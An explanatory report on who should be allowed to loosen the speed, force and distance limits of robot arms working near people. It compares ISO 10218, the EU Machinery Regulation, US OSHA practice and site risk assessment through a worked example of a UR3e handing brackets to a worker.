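# Who should be allowed to loosen physical safety limits on robots working near people

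## What the limits are and who can change them today

For most of their history, industrial robots worked behind fences. Manufacturers now also sell robot arms meant to work beside people. A person standing next to one depends on its safety limits, which are the maximum speed, force or pressure, or the minimum distance, that the robot must respect near people. Someone sets each limit, and that person or someone else can usually change it later.

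Suppose a UR3e, a small robot arm from the Danish manufacturer Universal Robots, sits on an assembly bench and hands metal brackets from a tray to a worker, who bolts them to a frame. The arm weighs 11.1 kg, lifts up to 3 kg and can move its tool at about 3 metres a second. The worker waits about a second for each bracket, and the production manager wants the arm to speed up. Universal Robots' *UR3e User Manual* (2026) describes one way to raise the arm's limits, a touchscreen slider that runs from "Most Restricted" to "Least Restricted". Whoever moves the slider needs a password, and the arm stays without power until they confirm the new values. The company adds that the slider's values are only suggestions and don't replace a risk assessment, the documented process of listing hazards, judging their severity and likelihood, and choosing protections.

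The manager may not need the slider to make the robot faster. The safety limit sets only the maximum speed, and the program sets the actual speed. If the limit is 1 metre a second and the program moves the arm at 0.4 metres a second, anyone who can edit the program can double the speed without changing a safety setting. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the person who did the risk assessment judged the maximum speed safe for this worker, bracket and bench, or looked only at the speed the arm was moving that day. Either way, the limit has been loosened in practice, because loosening a limit means changing a setting, tool, task or program so that the robot may hit harder, move faster or come closer than before.

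### The limits and the methods that rest on them

On the UR3e, anyone with the password can limit the speed and force of the tool and elbow, the arm's momentum (its mass times its speed), its mechanical power, and the time and distance it takes to stop. Virtual planes keep the tool and elbow out of chosen parts of the workspace. Each of these is a safety function, a monitored control function designed to fail safely. If the arm breaks a limit, the safety system immediately cuts power to the arm.

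The limits are less exact than they look on a touchscreen. Universal Robots says the speed limit is accurate to within 50 millimetres a second and the force limit to within 25 newtons, about the weight of a 2.5 kg bag. It also warns that the force limit is not reliable in two postures. When the arm is almost straight, it can produce high forces away from the base even at low speed, much like a locking knee. Something similar happens when the tool is close to the base and moves around it.

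This robot has no pressure setting, because pressure depends on the shape of whatever touches the person. With the same force setting, a push of 100 newtons produces 10 newtons per square centimetre through a padded surface of 10 square centimetres, but 100 newtons per square centimetre through the edge of a bracket with one square centimetre of contact.

Most protection comes from two methods. One, power and force limiting, allows contact between robot and person but keeps force and pressure under set values. The kind of contact matters. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by the robot-safety specialist Matthias Umbreit, distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a hand or other body part that cannot get away, from transient contact, in which it knocks the body part aside. Umbreit notes that pressure values matter most for sharp-edged tools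 and workpieces, and force values for broad contact such as a bump from the arm. The pressure values come from experiments in which volunteers reported when a machine's push began to hurt, and the force values come from a review of earlier research on injury.

Speed and separation monitoring is meant to prevent contact. A sensor such as a laser scanner detects a person approaching, and the robot slows or stops. The distance between them has to be large enough for the robot to stop before they meet, allowing for the movement of both. If a robot takes 300 milliseconds to stop, a person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 45 centimetres in that time. The robot's own travel and the sensor's delay add to the distance needed. So a faster arm, or a heavier one that takes longer to brake, needs more empty floor around it.

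Separation monitoring alone would be awkward for the bracket job because it would stop the arm short of the worker's hand, and the worker would have to lean in and take each bracket from a motionless gripper. An installation like this will probably rely on power and force limiting near the hand, perhaps with faster travel at the tray when nobody is close.

Sources differ on the number of methods. Inmotion's *Collaborative Robot Safety Standards*, a reference guide that covers the 2025 update, still lists four. The 2025 text itself has three: the two above and hand-guided control, in which a person steers the moving arm by hand. The fourth was a stop in which the robot holds still under power while someone is in the shared space. The trade blog PLCMasters reports that this stop is now called "monitored standstill". ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) still includes it, but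 as a general safety function available to any application.

That standard's contents list shows that ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, put the rules for separation distance in a normative annex, so anyone who uses this method and claims to follow the standard has to apply them. ISO put the limits for quasi-static and transient contact, the table of forces and pressures that most people mean by "the limit", in an informative annex, which is guidance. The main text still requires power and force limiting to meet its own conditions, and it has a clause on verifying biomechanical limits.

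### A standard for the arm and a standard for the job

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. ISO published the current edition in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The first of its two parts, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), is mainly for manufacturers. It defines the robot as "partly completed machinery", meaning an arm and its controller as shipped from the factory, with no tool or task. Part 2 is for whoever assembles the robot application, which adds the gripper or other tool, the workpiece, the task program and any supporting equipment.

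The new edition also absorbed ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), usually cited as ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification that first gave contact limits for work beside robots. Most of its requirements are now in Part 2, and those about the arm's own capabilities are in Part 1. ISO still lists the 2016 document as published and due for revision. DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, a project page of the German standards body, gives June 2025 as the start of work on a successor, a separate standard for biomechanical thresholds and data under a different ISO working group. The limits are therefore open to change again, less than two years after the standard that contains them came out.

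Neither part of ISO 10218 uses the term "collaborative robot", although salespeople and most engineers still do. ISO explains that collaboration "relates to the application and not to the robot alone", so only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. In the bracket job, for example, an arm whose force settings suit a rounded plastic gripper poses a different hazard once it holds a steel part with a raw edge, and its controller cannot detect the difference. Universal Robots says that its safety system neither protects nor monitors the tool on the end of the arm. ISO illustrates the point with a robot that handles a small hot metal bolt, which is more dangerous than one that handles a large box of paper tissues.

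A business can buy a robot arm with every safety function the manufacturer offers and still not have a collaborative application, because nobody has yet assessed the job the arm will do.

ISO wrote both parts for workplaces that keep the public out and admit only working adults. Part 2 excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can reach, medical and healthcare uses, and machines that lift or carry people. If the bracket arm moved to a café and handed cups to customers, ISO 10218 would no longer apply to it. The 2025 definition of an industrial robot includes an arm on a mobile platform, but the scope excludes hazards from the platform's movement. On that reading, the standard covers the arms of a humanoid robot in a warehouse but leaves its walking to other rules, and it covers neither the arms nor the walking in a private kitchen.

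For robots outside industry, the closest counterpart is ISO 13482. DIN's *Robotics* shows that the 2014 edition has "personal care robots" in its title, which fits a machine that helps someone out of a chair better than one that mops a shop. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers both personal and commercial service robots and sets requirements with physical contact in mind. In mid-2026 the replacement was still a final draft awaiting approval, so the older, narrower edition remained the published standard for robots near customers, children and visitors, who have the least training and the least say.

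### Who can touch what

The limits originate with a standards committee. *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) puts the membership of the group that revised ISO 10218 at 160, most of them from industry: robot manufacturers, integrators, accessory suppliers and businesses that use robots. Others came from testing laboratories and universities. Roberta Nelson Shea convenes the group and is also the compliance officer of Universal Robots. The drafting therefore relies heavily on people with something to sell, which is not improper, since the people who know how a robot arm behaves mostly work for firms that build them. ISO lists employees, such as trade unions, among the groups that could take part, but Nelson Shea's account of the membership doesn't mention any employee groups.

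The committees that write ISO standards cannot enforce them, and the standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or an insurer requires them. Regulators can write limits into law, inspect workplaces, take products off the market or give a standard legal weight. In the European Union, IBF Solutions reports, a company that follows the new ISO 10218 has been presumed since 7 September 2026 to meet the machinery rules the standard covers.

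The manufacturer decides which settings exist. When a UR3e has stopped outside its limits and someone has to move it back, it enters a recovery mode limited to 250 millimetres a second and 100 newtons, and nobody on site can change those values. This is a small example of a floor, a minimum protection that nobody may loosen, but most values are adjustable in normal operation. Manufacturers can also build a limit into the hardware, for example by using weak motors, so that no password can raise it. The 2025 edition has a new Class I for arms so weak that they pose no significant hazard on a reasonable assessment, and it allows them simpler safety controls.

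The integrator is the company that combines the robot, its tool and its task into a working installation. Universal Robots makes the integrator responsible for assessing the risks of the complete system, choosing the safety settings, protecting them with a password, validating the result and keeping the documents. The integrator is also responsible for "Ensuring safety measures are not modified", which may be difficult after it has handed over the installation.

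The deployer is the business that puts the robot to work, usually the employer. (ISO calls the deployer the "user", but that word is better kept for the individual at the bench.) The deployer sets the pace of production and, in practice, often holds the password. It may also be the integrator, in which case Part 2 applies to it, because the requirements cover integration work no matter who does it. Nelson Shea writes that many businesses buy the parts and assemble the installation themselves, and may think that Part 2 does not concern them.

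The international text covers deployers' duties after installation in less detail. The US trade journal ISHN notes that ISO standards do not address requirements for businesses that use robots, so American and Canadian experts wrote a third part for the US version, which The Robot Report dates to October 2025. The reasoning, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026), is that risk often comes less from the robot itself than from how people use, reconfigure or maintain it over time. *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026), a similar American document from the trade association A3, calls for deployers to manage changes to both the robot's application and its surroundings.

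How much the user, the person who works or lives with the robot, can change depends on which passwords have been set. On the UR3e, if a password protects the operating mode, a person in automatic mode can only load finished programs. Without that password, the worker can rewrite the task. A separate password protects the safety settings, but its protection depends on how people manage it. Universal Robots' *Safety Configuration* gives the factory-default safety password in public instructions for the newer software. The older software, according to the UR3e manual, asks for a new password when none exists, so the first person to open the menu can choose it.

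A bystander is anyone the robot can reach who has no say over its settings, such as a cleaner or a colleague walking to the loading bay. Bystanders can press the emergency stop if they know where it is.

### Ways a limit gets looser

Universal Robots arms display a safety checksum, a short code in the corner of the screen that changes when somebody applies new safety settings. The company tells integrators to instruct workers to check it before they go near the robot. The code depends only on the safety settings, so much of what makes an arm more dangerous can change without affecting it.

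| Change | Why the robot may hit harder or come closer | Does the checksum change? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher speed or force limit | The ceiling itself moves | Yes |
| Faster program under the same limit | The arm uses room the ceiling had left | No |
| New gripper | A narrower edge raises pressure; a longer tool reaches further | Only if someone also updates the tool in the safety settings |
| Heavier part | More mass arrives at the same speed | No |
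| New path or task | The arm may pass near the head or trap a hand against a fixture | No |
| Bench or fixture moved closer | A free space becomes a clamping point | No |
| Software update | It may add an option to switch a protection off | When someone uses the option |

Swapping a gripper is routine work that few people would think of as a safety decision, but it can leave the tip of the tool unmonitored. The UR3e checks tool speed and force at the flange where the tool attaches and at up to two other user-defined points. If someone fits a gripper 15 centimetres longer without moving those points, the new tip swings through a wider arc than any point the robot monitors, and so moves faster. The virtual planes hold back only the elbow and the defined tool points, so a longer tool can pass through them.

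To account for a heavier part, the controller relies on the payload figure in the program, which a programmer types in or measures with a built-in routine. Universal Robots presents this figure mostly as a way to keep motion smooth and avoid unwanted stops. Someone replacing an aluminium bracket with a steel one would have good reason to update the figure, but nothing would prompt them to revisit the risk assessment.

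Software updates are rarer but can change what is possible. By default, UR robots limit the torque of their wrist joints so that the arm does not clamp a person between the wrist, the load and its own forearm. Since software version 5.25, the manufacturer has let someone on site with the safety password turn this limit off, for instance to press harder in a job that needs controlled force. The company then expects other measures to deal with the clamping risk.

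Universal Robots lists unauthorised changes to the safety settings as a significant hazard that integrators should consider, but several entries in the table would not register as changes to those settings.

### Choosing, changing and answering

Arguments about who should control a robot's limits tend to conflate three questions: who sets a limit, who may change it afterwards, and who is accountable for the harm if it turns out to be wrong.

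In the bracket case, a committee published the force and pressure values, and an integrator chose the settings with those values in mind. After handover, anyone with the safety password can change the settings, and anyone who can edit the program can use up whatever margin the settings leave. Universal Robots states that its manual does not guarantee that the robot will not injure someone, even if the robot complies with every safety instruction. The company accepts no liability for uses it did not intend and makes the integrator responsible for reducing the risks adequately. The manual does not determine how a court would rule, and an employer has duties to its workers under workplace law regardless of what the manual contains.

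One could argue that experts should set the limit, the business using the robot should be free to adjust it, and the manufacturer should still pay compensation if the arm breaks someone's wrist. It is also possible to argue that one party should have all three roles, because a party that can change a limit without answering for the result will change it too readily. The production manager gains from a faster arm and may hold the password for changing the limit, while the worker risks the injury.

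## The case for limits fixed by law and built in by the manufacturer

A production manager who wants a robot arm to move faster can have it changed the same afternoon, because the slider, the password and the program are all on site. Supporters of limits fixed by law object to this. They want experts to set the maximum speed and force before the robot is sold, and manufacturers to build those limits into the machine, so that the workers beside it never have to argue for them.

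An agency worker in her second week is badly placed to refuse when someone asks for the robot to run faster. The person asking may also set her shifts and decide whether to renew her contract. She can object, but she is less likely to try than a union representative with twenty years' service, even though the raw edge of a bracket the robot is carrying would hurt both of them about equally. If nobody on site can raise the speed limit, neither has to bargain over it, and a cleaner walking past gets the same protection.

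Employers are also under pressure to loosen limits. Suppose two suppliers bid for the same contract, and one offers a lower price because it plans to run its robot arm faster. The other must do the same or lose the work, even if its own safety engineer advises against it. A limit that binds both removes this advantage, so a careful employer has a commercial reason to want one.

Having the manufacturer set the limits also saves each workshop from repeating the same expert work. Universal Robots can put a UR3e on a test rig and measure how far it travels after a stop command at each speed, load and posture, which a workshop of twelve people can't do. If a proper assessment of the arm took a specialist one week, a thousand workshops repeating it would take about twenty years of specialist time, and many of them would do it worse. A single design is also easier to correct. An authority that finds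 a fault in it can have every copy fixed or recalled, whereas a bad setting in one workshop may stay there until someone is hurt.

### What the European clause forbids

Much of what this argument calls for becomes a legal duty in the European Union on 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the new machinery law, replaces a 2006 directive. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, notes that the regulation applies directly in every member state and that its requirements are for manufacturers and other sellers, such as importers. Member states cannot keep a compliant robot off the market on safety grounds that the regulation covers. They may add rules on how employers install and use machines, but those rules cannot allow modifications that conflict with the regulation, so a national government cannot authorize anyone to loosen the limits the regulation requires.

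The most relevant passage is point 1.2.1 of Annex III, which lists what the design of a control system must ensure. Under item (d), the manufacturer establishes the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may modify settings or rules "where such modifications could lead to hazardous situations", including while the machine is learning. The law defines an operator as anyone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, so the production manager becomes an operator by using the slider. The annex later repeats the rule as an instruction to designers that such modifications "shall be prevented".

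The duty therefore falls on whoever designs the control system. The designer breaches point 1.2.1 by supplying a system that lets a manager raise a limit to a dangerous value. The manager who raises it does not breach that point, although he may well breach workplace law. A warning in the manual is unlikely to be enough, because the same annex requires designers first to eliminate the hazard or minimise the risk through the design itself, then to add protective measures, and only then to inform people about the remaining risk.

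The regulation allows some adjustment. Elsewhere, Annex III provides for people to select and adjust operating conditions safely, and it allows a machine to restrict some functions to certain categories of operator. Lowering a speed or force limit will rarely cause trouble. Raising one within a range already assessed as safe should also be lawful. If the risk assessment for the bracket job found speeds up to 1 metre a second acceptable, the manager may raise the limit from 0.6 to 1, but the control system has to stop him from raising it to 1.5 unless someone has assessed that speed too. Item (d) does not obviously apply to a new gripper, a heavier bracket or a bench pushed closer to the arm, because none of these is a setting or a rule.

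"Hazardous situations" is harder to interpret because the regulation defines "hazard" and "risk" but not this term. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk assessment, uses it for any circumstance in which a person is exposed to a hazard. By that definition, a worker beside a moving arm is always in a hazardous situation, and the proviso would cover almost every increase in speed. A manufacturer's lawyer might argue that it covers none, because the hazardous situation existed before the change. A court would probably choose a reading between these two and ask whether the modification could raise the risk above the level accepted in the risk assessment. That test is workable, but it depends on a document the manufacturer wrote.

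Official guidance has not resolved this. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's machinery expert group approved the first chapters of an official guide on 5 November 2026, eleven weeks before the regulation applies. Those chapters cover items (a) and (f) of point 1.2.1, on outside interference and logging, but not item (d). The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record that the Commission confirmed to the group in April that the finished guide will not be binding.

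Before the sale, the manufacturer mostly assesses its own machinery. Annex I of the regulation lists the kinds of machinery that need a stricter procedure, and industrial robots as such are not on it. The manufacturer of an ordinary robot installation therefore assesses it, signs the declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking without any outside body. Market surveillance authorities can later demand the documents and order corrections, but the European Commission described these authorities to the expert group as under-resourced.

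The regulation also sets no numerical limits for any of this, such as a maximum force on a hand or a maximum speed near a head. Any such limits come from harmonised standards, which are European standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal. Meeting these standards gives a presumption of compliance.

The legal manufacturer of a complete machine is whoever assembles it and either sells it under their own name or puts it into service for their own use. The maker of a bare arm has to meet only the requirements relevant to an arm. For the bracket job, the legal manufacturer is the integrator, and in a factory that built its own installation, it is the deployer. In such a factory, a law that appears to take the decision away from the production manager's employer actually leaves it with that employer, which must also do the manufacturer's paperwork.

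### When a change makes the deployer a manufacturer

The European Union regulation deals with later changes through the concept of substantial modification, which the old directive lacked. A physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in service is substantial only if it meets three conditions. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change. The change must affect safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. That danger must also require either guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

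Anyone who makes such a change, except a private individual altering a machine for their own use, legally becomes the manufacturer. They have to assess the risks, draw up technical documentation and keep it for ten years, carry out the conformity procedure, and declare on their sole responsibility that the machine complies. If the change affects only one machine in a larger assembly, these duties apply only to that machine.

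Three versions of the bracket job give different results:

- The manager raises the speed limit within the range that the integrator's documents allow. The integrator foresaw this, so it is not a substantial modification.
- The manager fits a longer steel gripper that swings past the worker's face, and the job now needs a laser scanner wired into the robot's safety controller. If the integrator did not plan for this, the manager's company becomes the manufacturer.
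- The manager fits a gripper with a harder edge, and padding would be enough to deal with the extra risk. The risk has gone up, but the remedy does not touch the safety control system, so the change probably falls short of the definition.

The second case appeals to supporters of fixed limits because whoever loosens the robot's limits also becomes responsible for the robot. A business that would rather not become a machinery manufacturer therefore has a reason to leave the limits alone. The third case is a real gap in the product rules, although an employer's duties under workplace law still apply.

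One drawback of the "foreseen or planned" test is that the more options a manufacturer describes in its manual, the fewer later changes count as substantial. Offering a wide range of speeds and a long list of approved tools therefore helps a company sell robots, because it keeps customers from taking on the manufacturer's role. Item (d) counters this by requiring the manufacturer to have assessed the whole range it offers, though how well that works depends on someone checking.

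The regulation also requires member states to set penalties for infringements by "economic operators", a term that covers manufacturers, their representatives, importers and distributors. A deployer that loosens a limit without making a substantial modification is none of these. A private individual who reprograms a household robot for their own use is exempt from the manufacturer's duties even if the modification is substantial and children live in the house.

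### Safety functions that learn

The regulation is strictest about machine learning that protects people. An outside body must always be involved in assessing products listed in Part A of Annex I, which has six categories according to the European Parliament's summary. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems embedded in them to perform a safety function. For these machines, the outside assessment covers only the embedded system.

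The outside body is a notified body, a testing or certification organisation that a national government has put forward for the task. The manufacturer can have this body examine a sample of the design, and then build its machines to match that sample. The manufacturer can also have the body approve and monitor its whole quality system, or examine a single machine.

On the bracket bench, a camera that has learned to recognise hands and slows the arm when it detects one would need assessment by a notified body. A conventional laser scanner doing the same job belongs to Part B, where the manufacturer may assess the device itself if it fully applies suitable harmonised standards. A learned model that only decides how to grip the bracket, while an ordinary safety controller caps the speed, is in neither part. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is less clear how to classify a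 safety network that engineers train at the factory and then freeze, since it has learned but no longer evolves.

Until this summer, such safety functions were also due to come directly under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that on 27 July 2026. It moved the machinery regulation to a different section of the AI Act's first annex, so the Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to Annex III of the machinery regulation by delegated act, a form of secondary law that the Commission adopts itself and that either the Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data governance, human oversight,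 quality management and the reporting of serious incidents. In the meantime, a manufacturer can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

Supporters of the change thought one machine was subject to two sets of rules. The law firm Linklaters says the negotiations aimed for a lighter regime for AI in industrial products, to build on Europe's strengths in applying the technology. Negotiators considered the same treatment for medical devices and toys but left them out. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects businesses to carry out one set of tests and paperwork instead of two, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), written because the machinery rules apply in Northern Ireland. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks in Europe, describes the change as a reorganisation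 of duties and adds that its effect depends on what the delegated act contains.

Trade unions see it differently. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) attribute the change to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. They imagine a forklift whose learned braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, and ask what law would require anyone to have tested the system properly. They argue that standards can fill in the detail of a legal requirement but cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, reports that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

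The same omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for AI in every kind of product to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have waited anyway, and item (d) and the notified bodies' role both start in January 2027. This weakens the unions' worry about a gap until 2028. Their worry about content is stronger, because elected legislators had already written the requirements for high-risk AI and the Commission will now rewrite them for machines, with room to adapt them.

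The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade explains that AI in a machine is high-risk only if it serves as a safety component and Annex I provides for outside assessment of the product. It expects few current machines to qualify. The omnibus adds that AI meant solely for automation, convenience or better performance has no safety function, and that the provider determines the intended purpose. A provider still cannot avoid high-risk status just by describing the AI this way, because the definition of a safety component also covers components whose failure would endanger people.

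### The American alternative

The United States has no equivalent of item (d). Its main robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is the American version of ISO 10218 and is voluntary. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, has general rules on guarding machines but no standard specific to robots. Where no specific standard applies, it relies on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that cause or are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

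The American system differs from the European one in three ways. The duty falls on the employer, so a manufacturer that builds an arm with no fixed limits is held accountable mainly through product liability suits. Inspectors usually arrive after the installation is running, and often after an injury. They must also meet a high threshold, which is to show that a hazard was likely to cause serious physical harm. An inspector would struggle to show this for an arm that bruises a worker's forearm twice a week, even though the contact would be painful and might exceed the values in the standard. The standard still has some legal weight, because the regulator can cite it as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard.

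Humanoid robots have prompted early steps toward further safety measures. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a notice of 23 November from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the federal research institute for workplace safety. Its eight questions include which hazards deserve most attention, which tests would show how safe a humanoid is in realistic conditions, and which safety controls and design features should get priority. NIOSH suggests that experience with fixed industrial robots may not fully answer questions about machines that walk, act autonomously or run software that changes after delivery. It proposes no rules and has no power to issue binding ones. Comments close on 22 February 2027, a month after the European regulation starts to apply.

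One argument for American practice is that nobody yet knows the right limits for a walking robot, and a premature rule could fix the wrong ones. But until there is a rule, the manufacturer and the deployer choose the limits, and workers are exposed to whatever they choose while the research goes on.

### Slow rules and interested authors

Opponents of fixed limits complain that rules lag behind machines, and plenty of evidence supports them. The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years. In January, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the European machine tool industry, asked for a delay to the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity provisions because the relevant standards were not due until late in the year. In April, the European Commission told its expert group that it did not foresee a delay and that the guidance on AI was still pending.

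Part of the answer is that the regulation states results and leaves the technical detail to standards, which committees can revise without new legislation. The Commission can also amend the Annex I list by delegated act. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports Commission proposals from October to speed up European standardisation.

It matters less that the law is slow to change when it sets contact limits, because the human hand doesn't change between editions of a standard. A rule about how a robot should detect people may be obsolete in five years, but a limit on how hard it may squeeze a finger becomes outdated only if researchers measure more accurately how much force a finger can tolerate. The delay is a good reason to keep sensors and software architectures out of the law, but not to leave out contact limits.

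The objection about commercial motives is more serious. Slow arms are hard to sell, which gives manufacturers a reason to set loose limits. UR arms, for example, have an option to switch off the wrist-torque limit for customers who need more force. Manufacturers can also err in the other direction, with a very low default that protects them in court and leaves the customer to raise it. Supporters of built-in limits reply that a manufacturer has more to lose than any single deployer. Under the regulation, a company with reason to believe that its machine does not comply must correct, withdraw or recall it immediately, and must tell the authorities if it presents a risk. One bad limit could mean recalling thousands of arms. How much this threat deters manufacturers depends on how likely a bad limit is to be discovered, and the Commission itself regards enforcement capacity as insufficient.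 Under current European law, no independent body checks the limits on ordinary robots before sale, which is the weakest part of the case for built-in limits.

A related complaint is that industry controls standards committees such as the one that revised ISO 10218, but in Europe public authorities can check the committees' work. The Commission assesses a standard before publishing its reference and can attach restrictions. It can also write common specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something unsuitable. Member states can object to a standard already in force. According to the April minutes, France did so over ride-on lawnmowers, using accident data on machines that tip over. France also warned that a draft revision of ISO 12100 would accept alternatives to physical guards where the regulation appears to require guards. The European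 trade unions' research institute attended the same meeting and questioned the regulation's wording on seat belts.

These checks are real but slow. The lawnmower standard dates from 2013, and in April the Commission put the objection on the agenda for the next meeting. The October proposals would also give smaller companies more say in writing standards. That may be fair to them, but it would add employers to committees that already have few employees.

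### What became of the fixed numbers

Regulators and committees have tried setting a single limit, and the results are the best evidence for the objection that one number suits few tasks. The 2006 edition of ISO 10218-1 allowed a robot to work in contact with people if its design or controls held it to either 80 watts of mechanical power or 150 newtons of static force, measured at the flange or tool. Anyone could check these figures, and no customer could dispute them.

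The 80-watt and 150-newton caps were poor measures of the risk of injury. Power is force multiplied by speed, so an 80-watt cap allows 80 newtons at 1 metre a second and 320 newtons at 0.25 metres a second. The slower arm may push four times as hard, even though a hand trapped against a fixture can be injured at low speed. A cap on motor power also doesn't limit the energy of a collision. In one second an 80-watt motor can put 80 joules into a moving mass, enough in principle to bring 40 kg to 2 metres a second. The 150-newton cap was the same for a forearm as for a face, and for a padded surface as for the edge of a bracket.

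The 2011 edition dropped both figures and left the values to the risk assessment, with a technical specification to follow. That specification, ISO/TS 15066, came out in 2016 and improved on the crude earlier figures by giving separate values for different parts of the body. For the five years in between, the international standard gave no values, so each integrator had to find its own.

Japan used an 80-watt limit differently, to decide which robots needed a fence. Its safety ordinance requires employers to fence off industrial robots or take equivalent measures where a running robot could endanger workers, but a 1983 notice exempted machines whose largest drive motor is rated at 80 watts or less. The limit applies to each motor separately, so an arm with six 80-watt motors passes even though their ratings total 480 watts. In December 2013 the labour ministry relaxed the rule. A more powerful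 robot may now work without a fence if the employer's risk assessment finds no danger to workers, or if the robot and its installation meet the 2011 ISO standards. The change opened Japanese factories to stronger collaborative arms. It also means that the employer's judgement can now replace a rating that an inspector could read off a motor's nameplate.

South Korea gives the state more control over the decision. Article 223 of its occupational safety rules requires a fence at least 1.8 metres high around a working robot, or sensing devices such as safety mats where a fence will not fit. An employer may do without these if the labour minister recognises that the robot meets Korean or internationally accepted safety standards. The requirements for an exemption can therefore change as the standards improve, but employers cannot exempt themselves.

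This history doesn't show that fixed limits must fail. The 80-watt rule failed because power is a poor proxy for harm, and a table of forces and pressures for each part of the body avoids that mistake. Manufacturers can also build in limits without knowing the job, such as a top speed, a maximum joint torque and a guaranteed stopping time. But they can't know the shape of the bracket in advance, and the pressure on a hand depends on it. A single force limit would either let a raw steel edge cut someone or needlessly restrict every customer who handles rounded plastic caps.

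## The case for limits set by the business that runs the robot

Integrators and safety engineers often use the same raw steel edge to argue that the business running the robot should set its limits. They say the danger depends on the robot's tool, the part it carries, the layout around it and the task, and only people on site know all four. A slow, weak arm holding a blade can cut a worker's hand open, while an arm moving at 3 metres a second behind a locked fence can't touch anyone.

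The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) accepts much of this in its technical manual for inspectors. It warns that even a harmless-looking robot that lifts only 3 kg, such as the UR3e, can end up in a very dangerous application. It also calls for a separate risk assessment for each robot installation, even when the equipment is identical, because two identical robots may carry different parts along different paths, and one may stand next to a walkway and the other next to a wall, where it could pin someone.

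How hard a robot arm hits someone depends partly on the height of the bench. For *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020), Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues drove two robot arms into a force gauge 934 times at different speeds and positions. At the same speed, the force could more than double from one part of an arm's workspace to another. The formula they fitted for the UR10e, a larger relative of the UR3e, gives about 390 newtons for a downward impact at 0.3 metres a second, 70 centimetres out from the base and 14 centimetres above it. If the point of impact is 32 centimetres higher, the force falls to about 240 newtons. ISO/TS 15066 allows 280 newtons for a brief impact on the hand, so the same arm at the same speed would exceed the limit at the lower bench but not at the higher one.

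A business that knows these details can set a tight limit where contact is likely, such as near the worker's hand, and a looser one elsewhere. A single limit strict enough for the worst case would slow the whole cycle, and some businesses would respond by putting the robot behind a fence or going back to lifting by hand.

### How a site risk assessment works

This argument relies on the deployer, or an integrator working for it, assessing the site properly. OSHA's manual and DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describe the process. Both predate the 2025 standard.

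OSHA recommends a team led by someone who knows both the process and the assessment method, with the affected workers taking part. The team lists the tasks, then the hazards of each. For the bracket job, the tasks would include filling the tray, taking a bracket from the gripper, clearing a jam and cleaning the bench.

The business lists the ways the robot and a person could come into contact. DGUV suggests assuming that people will reach into the work area, deliberately or by reflex, lean over to watch, deal with faults, pick up fallen parts, and get bumped by the arm, tool or workpiece. The worker at the bracket bench might grab a dropped bracket just as the gripper comes down on the tray, or lean forward and hit her shoulder on the robot's elbow.

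**Body region and contact type.** The gripper could clamp her hand against the tray, which is quasi-static contact. Her shoulder can move away, so contact there is transient. DGUV wants the layout to keep the robot away from the head and rules out any contact with the eyes or larynx. If designers cannot prevent clamping entirely, only the hands and arms should be at risk of it.

To measure force and pressure, a technician fixes a test device where the hand would be and lets the robot run into it. The device imitates the body with a spring and, for some body regions, a layer of damping material. DGUV gives a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for the hand, 10 for the abdomen and 150 for the forehead, so a force of 150 newtons compresses the hand spring by 2 millimetres. The device should take at least 1,000 readings a second, because the first peak is very short.

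DGUV lets the technician rely only on limits that are safety functions. In the bracket job, the technician therefore has to base the test on the safety limit of 1 metre a second, not the program's 0.4. That assessment would still apply after the production manager doubled the program speed to 0.8, provided the path and tool stayed the same.

The contact fails the test if either force or pressure is over its limit. For a clamped hand, the sustained force has to stay under 140 newtons and any initial peak under 280. The usual first remedy is to lower the robot's force and speed limits. If the pressure is still too high, someone has to change the design, for example by padding the gripper or turning the bracket so that a flat face makes contact first. Then the technician measures again.

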